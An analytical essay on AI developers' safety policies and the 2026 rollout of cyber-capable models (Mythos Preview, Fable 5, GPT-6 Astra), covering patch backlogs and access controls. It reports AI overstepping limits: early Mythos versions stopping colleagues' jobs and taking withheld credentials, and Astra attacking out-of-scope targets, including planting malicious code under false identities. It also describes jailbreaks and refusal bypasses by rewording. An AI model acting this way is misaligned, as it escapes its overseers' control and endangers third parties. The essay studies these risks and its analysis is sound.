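Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the threats the company has considered, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic can therefore release a model that it has concluded poses a serious risk, as long as it gives its reasons.

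The rules are stricter when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by what competitors are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and show how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

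Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. One goal is to develop an in-house method of attacking its safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program do.

An appendix to Anthropic's safety policy contains the closest thing the policy still has to a promise to pause. It covers three situations, each of which depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

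| Situation | Condition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
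| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These conditions are hard to meet, because a single competitor close behind ends the first commitment and a single careless competitor ends the second. If Anthropic were level with one careful rival and one careless one, neither commitment would require it to wait. Yet a developer is most likely to argue that deployment is urgent when it is in a close race with a careless rival.

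"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning. Under version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, describes a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably stems from automated research. A model could be extremely dangerous in hackers' hands without meeting either description.

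Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0 removed that listing. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to doubt that such attacks would be catastrophic. So when Anthropic decided who would get access to Mythos Preview, none of its thresholds required it to hold the model back or specified which safeguards would have been enough.

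### The dispute over the dropped promise

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, first reacted to version 3.0 with alarm. The promise to pause had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have shown governments that the company believed its own warnings. They thought a report acknowledging unacceptable risk while defending the release would not cause the same stir. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

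On a closer reading, they came to accept the new policy, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an existing escape clause to relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, which would have tempted it to understate the danger its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they considered the most honest choice. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

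Their case for honesty is good, but it does not show that Anthropic had to give up so much. They propose promises that would have put little burden on it, such as requiring the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability, or guaranteeing a minimum of staff or money for the roadmap. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

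Anthropic has addressed some of this. In April it added a sentence saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, though it described the change as mostly a clarification. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report. Without such a request, a review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic says that it wants to make reviews routine, but that no well-established organizations do them yet.

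### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Unlike Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's has thresholds for cyberattacks. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, either by running complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft. It must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company, and safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before using it widely in-house.

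A model is at the Critical level if, given suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's instruction for such a model is to "halt further development" until the company has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough.

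When OpenAI adopted this version in April 2025, it had not written those standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out the omission. OpenAI stated in the framework that it had no such model yet and expected to update the text before it had one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a separate document on its legal duties.

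The update had not appeared by August, when OpenAI found that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Meanwhile, it paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements but continued some training and testing. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

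A weakness of the instruction to halt is that OpenAI decides which standards are adequate, and the halt ends once it has specified them. If OpenAI believes that defenders need the model urgently, it has a reason to write the standards quickly and perhaps to make them easier to meet. The promise would be firmer if OpenAI wrote the standards before it developed the model, as it had intended.

Developers also decide which dangers their policies cover. In the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and mostly needed a response from society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need such a response, but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook." A developer could also stop tracking cyberattacks, provided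 it was willing to make the change publicly.

### When a rival's model lowers the bar

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce it publicly.
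- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

If a rival has published its model's weights with no safeguards, almost any restriction on OpenAI's model would be more protective, so most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk. For that condition, OpenAI itself judges the harder question of how much a second dangerous model adds to the risk from the first. A second model might add little if it had the same abilities as the first, but a lot if it were better at exploits, cheaper to run or easier for beginners to use.

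The clause is also of little use to a developer that wants to give defenders a head start. Suppose OpenAI has a dangerous model nine months before anyone else, and its safeguards are unfinished. OpenAI cannot invoke the clause because no rival has released a comparable model. If a rival releases one with weak safeguards in the ninth month, OpenAI can relax its own safeguards, but attackers now have the rival's model and defenders have lost their head start. Even a well-founded warning that attackers will soon catch up does not satisfy the clause.

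Anthropic has more freedom to argue from a forecast, because its risk reports can consider what competitors' models will be able to do as well as what they can do now. The earlier escape clause already allowed for a competitor that was about to cross a threshold. The added freedom makes the policy more useful in a real emergency, but it also lets Anthropic rely on forecasts that outsiders cannot easily check.

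Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar policy within months of Anthropic's. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if other companies do not adopt them too. Google added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is also a competitive exception, but it has no list of conditions like OpenAI's.

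### Is there an exception for defense?

Anthropic's first policy said the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency." Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened. The policy limited this exception to cases "where AI itself is helpful in such defense." The clause was meant for threats to the whole world, so an imminent criminal attack on hospitals would have fallen well short of it.

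The second version broadened the exception and removed its defensive purpose. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic no longer had to show that its own model would help anyone defend themselves, and the exception applied even if the other developer threatened no one in particular.

Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework has an explicit exception for defensive benefit. Anthropic can still count that benefit when it weighs benefits against risks in its risk reports. It could argue, for instance, that a model will help hospitals fix more security flaws than criminals will exploit. But its policy does not specify what evidence such an argument needs, how likely the threat must be, or how soon the missing safeguards must follow.

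OpenAI has less room to make the same argument. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's abilities, the harm they could do, the safeguards themselves and the risk already created by other companies' models. This list does not include benefits to defenders. OpenAI might be able to count them indirectly, under the condition about overall risk, if it could show that defensive use would prevent more severe harm than misuse would cause. But that condition applies only after a rival has released or built an inadequately protected model.

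Both companies have had another way to help defenders early, because their policies have treated trusted access as a safeguard. OpenAI accepts the argument that the people who get a model will not use it to cause severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 revision required intensive testing by outside or in-house attackers before general release, but only access controls and monitoring when users were sufficiently trusted. A developer can therefore give selected defenders a model whose safeguards would not be good enough for public release, without claiming an exception.

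Limiting access to approved users is easier to defend than a general plea of urgency, because the developer has to make a specific claim about specific users. But that claim covers only deliberate misuse, so OpenAI's framework requires separate safeguards against theft and against the model's own actions. A list of approved users cannot replace those safeguards.

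## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview turned the dispute over whether to move early or wait into a practical decision. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of defenders through Project Glasswing. The project has since run for eight months, long enough to count the fixes and the failures.

### What Anthropic knew in April

Early in training, Claude Mythos Preview looked so capable that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use a model widely. Internal use began on February 24. Over the following weeks, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers on its own, according to the system card.

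Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox but had written working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this into a standard test with 50 groups of crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model had to pick a promising crash and use it to take control of the program, without having to get past the browser's sandbox and other outer defenses. Mythos Preview could exploit four of the underlying bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

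Outside testers found limits as well. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network was small and poorly secured, and nobody was defending it. The model failed in a simulated industrial plant, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. By May, the British government's AI Security Institute had reported that the model had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks.

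Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills would speed up attackers if anyone could buy access, and it withheld the model from general release although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. The Project Glasswing partners maintained software that many others rely on, and their terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

### What the partners' version lacked

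Anthropic monitored the partners' cybersecurity work but blocked none of it. It did block most help with chemical and biological weapons, using the same kind of classifiers as on its public models. Mythos Preview therefore had strong protection against chemical and biological misuse, which Glasswing partners were unlikely to attempt, but only monitoring against cyber misuse, the danger that had kept the model off the market.

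The model's trained reluctance to help was the remaining safeguard against a partner's employee using it for a cyberattack. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and other applications, used the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories and described the results in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026). The model refused to look for flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In another case, it confirmed several serious memory bugs but declined to write a demonstration exploit until someone reworded the request. Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were real but too inconsistent to serve as a safety boundary on their own.

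The model's own behavior was another weak point. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one of these versions to stop a single test job, it shut down everyone's similar jobs across the company, despite a warning to be careful. Others took passwords and access keys from a computer's memory after Anthropic had deliberately withheld them. The company admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, because its automated tests could not reproduce long working sessions on networked computers. Some outside pilot users also had early versions.

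Anthropic considered the final version much improved and the best behaved model it had ever trained. It also thought this version probably posed the greatest risk from misbehavior of any model it had released. Both can be true because people give a capable model harder tasks and more access, and watch it less closely. Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse, but left that decision to them.

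The interim safeguards were contract terms, monitoring, the partners' own care and a short list of users. The user list was the most important of these, and it failed on the first day.

### The launch-day access failure

A handful of people in a private online forum started using Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing a person familiar with the matter and documents Bloomberg had seen. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group was an outside contractor for Anthropic. The group had used the model continuously since the launch and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

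Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. That claim depends mainly on Bloomberg's reporting, because Anthropic said at the time only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. Anthropic did not confirm how many people got in, what they asked for, or whether anyone else had used the same route.

Unapproved users had access to the model for two weeks, a long time given that its main protection was a list of approved users. The probes looked for dangerous requests, so they had little to detect when people asked for harmless things. Checking who was using the model, and from where, would have been more useful here than checking what they asked for.

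David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This is a fair objection to measuring a program's risk by the number of organizations in it. Lindner also inferred that China must already have broken in, but that does not follow. The forum's members used the model through a vendor's environment, and nobody reported that they had copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

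The harm seems to have been slight. But the argument for trusted access over general release depends on vetting removing most of the risk, and this vetting did not cover everyone who could reach the model.

### From 37,966 findings to 629 patches

Anthropic reported in its May update that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in the first weeks. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. For most partners, the public figures cover only the flaws they found, so it is unknown how many they fixed.

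More is public about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By May it had scanned over 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but they agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical.

The next table shows open-source findings of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that quoted Anthropic's new public dashboard. The November figures come from a later version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

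| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported roughly 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, if all the reports were real.

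Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by November and confirmed 94% of them. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. This can leave maintainers with much of the checking. The project that maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). One project is weak evidence about the rest, but assessing 25 reports without finding a serious flaw was a poor use of its volunteers' time.

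VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is harsher about the program as a whole. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidates. The dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date, and VulnCheck had already noticed a mismatch in September, when it showed 421. The dashboard may be more complete because it includes patches that maintainers released without answering Anthropic's report, but outsiders cannot reconcile the two figures. By either count, maintainers have fixed a small minority of the flaws reported to them.

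In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained about this lack of detail. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Its ledger partly solves this problem. For each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the ledger lists a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic did not invent or change the finding after publishing the hash, but not that the finding is a real or important flaw.

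VulnCheck also tracked 442 publicly numbered flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be so, but attacks would also be rare if defenders had patched the flaws in time.

### Why fixes lag behind findings

People still do most of the work after discovery. Anthropic can run more copies of a model within minutes, but it cannot add maintainers, and many of them were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports. The reviewers fell behind too. By November they had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 1,862. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were real flaws that nobody had had time to report.

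The wait is also risky because other people find the same flaws in the meantime. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. That is harmless when a defender finds the flaw, but an attacker could have found those 18 too.

Letting the model write the patches is of limited help. When Cloudflare tried it, a few patches fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare also knew of security teams that now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, and warned that teams whose tests take a day can't do this without skipping them. It prefers to design systems so that a single flaw gives an attacker little. Cloudflare sells products that do this, but the advice is sound because such designs protect users whose patches are late.

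Organizations that own their code can patch it much faster. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within one release. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws by then, though the comparison is rough because the Claude Security figure covers all severities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to fix their own code directly, while open-source fixes go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. In November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

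The backlog is a reason to start early, because repairs are slow, but a maintainer with a hundred unread reports gains nothing from a thousand more. The case for urgency is therefore strong for a company like Mozilla, which can fix a flaw within weeks of finding it. For a project with two volunteers, money and skilled help would do more good than a stronger model, and neither requires anyone to deploy before safeguards are complete.

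Opus 4.7's success also shows that much of the work needed only a model already on sale. Other leading models that Cloudflare ran through the same process found a fair number of the same bugs but could not combine several small ones into a single serious attack. Early access to Mythos Preview added the most when defenders needed to know whether a collection of minor flaws was dangerous.

Anthropic has changed some of its methods. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can opt into. VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the work of checking onto the projects. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic also plans to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90. The shorter deadline will put pressure on slow vendors, but it will also expose users sooner when a maintainer cannot fix a flaw in time.

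### Large firms first

The early partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. These companies already had some of the best security teams in the world. Lindner thought that AI-driven attacks would hit smaller companies hardest, because they may not be able to keep up.

Anthropic started with large firms because a fix from a company like Microsoft or Apple protects every customer who installs the update. Supervising 50 partners is also easier than supervising 50,000. This approach helps people who use the partners' software, but it does much less for a water utility running old equipment from a small supplier.

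Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join the program, including power, water and health care organizations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic still chose partners by how many people they reached, and estimated that a major attack on any one of most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The program had included some open-source partners from the start, but two months after the launch, Anthropic named maintainers of critical open-source software as a priority for later rounds. Until then, most of them received the model's reports but did not have access to the model.

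Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, two hundred partners would be 0.2% of it. No vetted program could have reached the rest quickly, which is why Anthropic kept promising a general release.

### One model in two versions

That release came on June 9, as two products built on the same model and covered by the same Anthropic system card. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity or most of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity blocks lifted, went to Glasswing partners to replace Mythos Preview at less than half the price.

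A week earlier, Anthropic had repeated that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards "both strong and precise enough" for such a release. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that it had tuned them to catch harmless requests too, so that it could release the model quickly, and that they would take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Blocking too much served as an interim safeguard. This is a sensible choice if a developer has to release early, because the burden of unfinished work falls on customers with legitimate questions rather than on possible victims of attacks.

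Blocking too much also makes the safeguards harder to defeat, because a trick that gets slightly past them will reach only requests that were probably harmless. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful help, is a greater worry. Outsiders competing for rewards found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule them out entirely. To catch attacks that the classifiers missed, Anthropic started keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' data.

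### The withdrawal in June

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models, whether they were inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

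The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to point out several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this added almost no risk. Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also tested other companies' public models, so outsiders could check it.

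The government had some reason for caution. If researchers found a minor bypass within days, others might find a major one, and the British tests also suggested this. That risk could justify limiting Fable 5 while testers kept looking. It does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a bypass because their cybersecurity blocks were already off. The order makes more sense if officials objected to any foreign access to such a powerful model, but then a report about jailbreaking was weak evidence for it.

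Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release. It wanted a transparent process set by law, and it warned that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, almost no developer could release anything new. The warning seems right, because no one knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Glasswing's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic had added a classifier that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

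### What defenders lost in those weeks

More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quoted Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who said the halt left defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of advanced AI.

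Many of the existing partners lost less than that suggests, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview. Techzine reported that a number of Glasswing organizations, including the industrial security company Dragos, kept using it. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Mythos 5 was also cheaper, but these partners had had it for three days when they lost access.

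Ordinary customers lost Fable 5, a much better general model than its predecessor. They lost little for security work, because Fable 5 had passed those requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Those still waiting for access, such as security firms hoping to join the wider access program that Anthropic had just announced, had the best grounds for complaint, because they now had to wait longer and had no comparable model in the meantime.

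Nobody has measured how many flaws stayed unpatched because of the withdrawal. The number is probably small, because maintainers already had well over a thousand unpatched reports in May and would still have had plenty to fix during a few weeks of slower searching. The withdrawal would have done far more harm if defenders had been fixing flaws as fast as models found them.

Trust also suffered, though less visibly. A hospital or bank that builds its defenses around a model needs to know that the model will still be available next week. Gloster pointed out that many people on security teams are not US citizens, and that a broad ban could split those teams and push some of them towards less transparent workarounds.

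### Did the safeguards arrive in time?

Nine weeks separated Mythos Preview's limited release from Fable 5's general release. On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the strongest cybersecurity model in the world when it launched, and OpenAI did not make GPT-6 Astra generally available until September. On that timeline the safeguards came first by at least several weeks, even counting only from July 1.

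This is less of a success than it sounds, because the comparison depends on Anthropic's own ranking of its model and covers only models that companies have made public. If China already had a similar model, as CSIS considers possible, the attackers who worry governments most had the capability before the safeguards were ready.

The general release also did not give the public what Glasswing's partners had. Anthropic made a Mythos-class model safe to sell largely by routing security questions to a weaker model. A small software maker could buy Fable 5 in July but could not use the model's best skills to look for flaws in its own code. Anthropic kept this division when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. In October it merged Glasswing with its verification program to form three tiers of access, which Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is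 Still the Hard Part*. More defenders can now apply, but they still need to be accepted. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newest restricted version finds flaws better and breaks out of sandboxes less often in controlled tests.

Safeguards on Fable 5 can only stop people from misusing Fable 5. Anthropic's stated reason for hurrying was the danger that someone else would release a comparable model without safeguards. Against that model, defenders could rely only on the fixes they had already made and any other defenses they had built.

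## OpenAI's delay of Astra and its models for approved defenders

Four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI made two decisions within three days that seem to conflict. On August 7, 2026, it announced that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused some of its work on the model. On August 10, it gave approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer requests. It released Astra to the public on September 3, and on November 5 it gave selected customers a specialist version, GPT-6 Cyber.

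OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards were strong enough for the general public, while its case for releasing the defenders' models relied mostly on knowing who the users were.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after the company concluded it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tightened limits on network access and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

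OpenAI had already stopped some training for a different reason. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it halted certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28. When it confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

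The longest pauses therefore affected Astra's successors more than Astra itself. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the August 7 finding, so the finding delayed it by at most that long. Nobody has measured what defenders lost in that time, but they could still use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model until then, and approved defenders also had GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Outside evaluators had little time to test Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not complete its tests of how well monitors can supervise Astra when it works as an agent. A slightly longer delay would have let both gather more evidence.

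### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The best evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised the work for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

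Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, is weaker evidence because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days during the test.

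The security lab Irregular also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

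This differs from OpenAI's own result, perhaps because the tests used different targets or time limits. Since the results disagreed, the higher rating was the cautious choice, and it made OpenAI's release harder to justify.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's 95% confidence interval, 88.4% to 94.4%, is well above Sol's. Other AI models had written the prompts to trick earlier OpenAI models. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so training on the same attacker does not fully explain the result. Still, prompts written to trick older models tend to make a newer model look more resistant than it is.

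OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that check conversations in public use, so the remaining 8.5% is not the success rate of attacks on the product people can buy. It also doesn't measure how often ordinary requests lead to harmful answers, because few users write prompts like these. A single harmful answer may also be only a small part of what an attack needs.

Refusals cannot be the only barrier, because an attacker can try again. If every new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Prompts that use the same trick tend to fail together, which lowers that chance, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it.

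A second layer helps a great deal if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers stop 95% of the harmful answers that get past the model's refusals. Each attempt then has about a 0.4% chance of success, and an attacker needs roughly 160 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI may well have suspended the account by then. But if the same disguise works against both the model and the classifiers, the second layer adds much less.

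Tests of the whole system are therefore more informative than the 91.5% figure. OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards, and none produced a working exploit on ExploitBench. Its automated search for new jailbreaks, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on AI chips, found some that got Astra to help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing. Four outside firms, which could see which layer had blocked their attempts, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI still expects that some universal jailbreaks exist and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

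On this evidence, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." By its own standard, it waited until the safeguards were complete before releasing Astra. OpenAI applied that standard while it was revising the framework that contains it, a revision it had announced in August.

### Whether Astra stays within bounds

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. It gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs.

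AISI ran a different test and got a worse result. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges after earlier attempts had failed, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra acted against targets outside the challenge. In some of these runs, it tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects, using false identities and legitimate contributions to win the developers' trust. The outside targets were also simulated, so nobody was harmed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

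Astra often suspected that its environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it, so it is unclear how it would behave on a real network. Its suspicion is only partly reassuring, because models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

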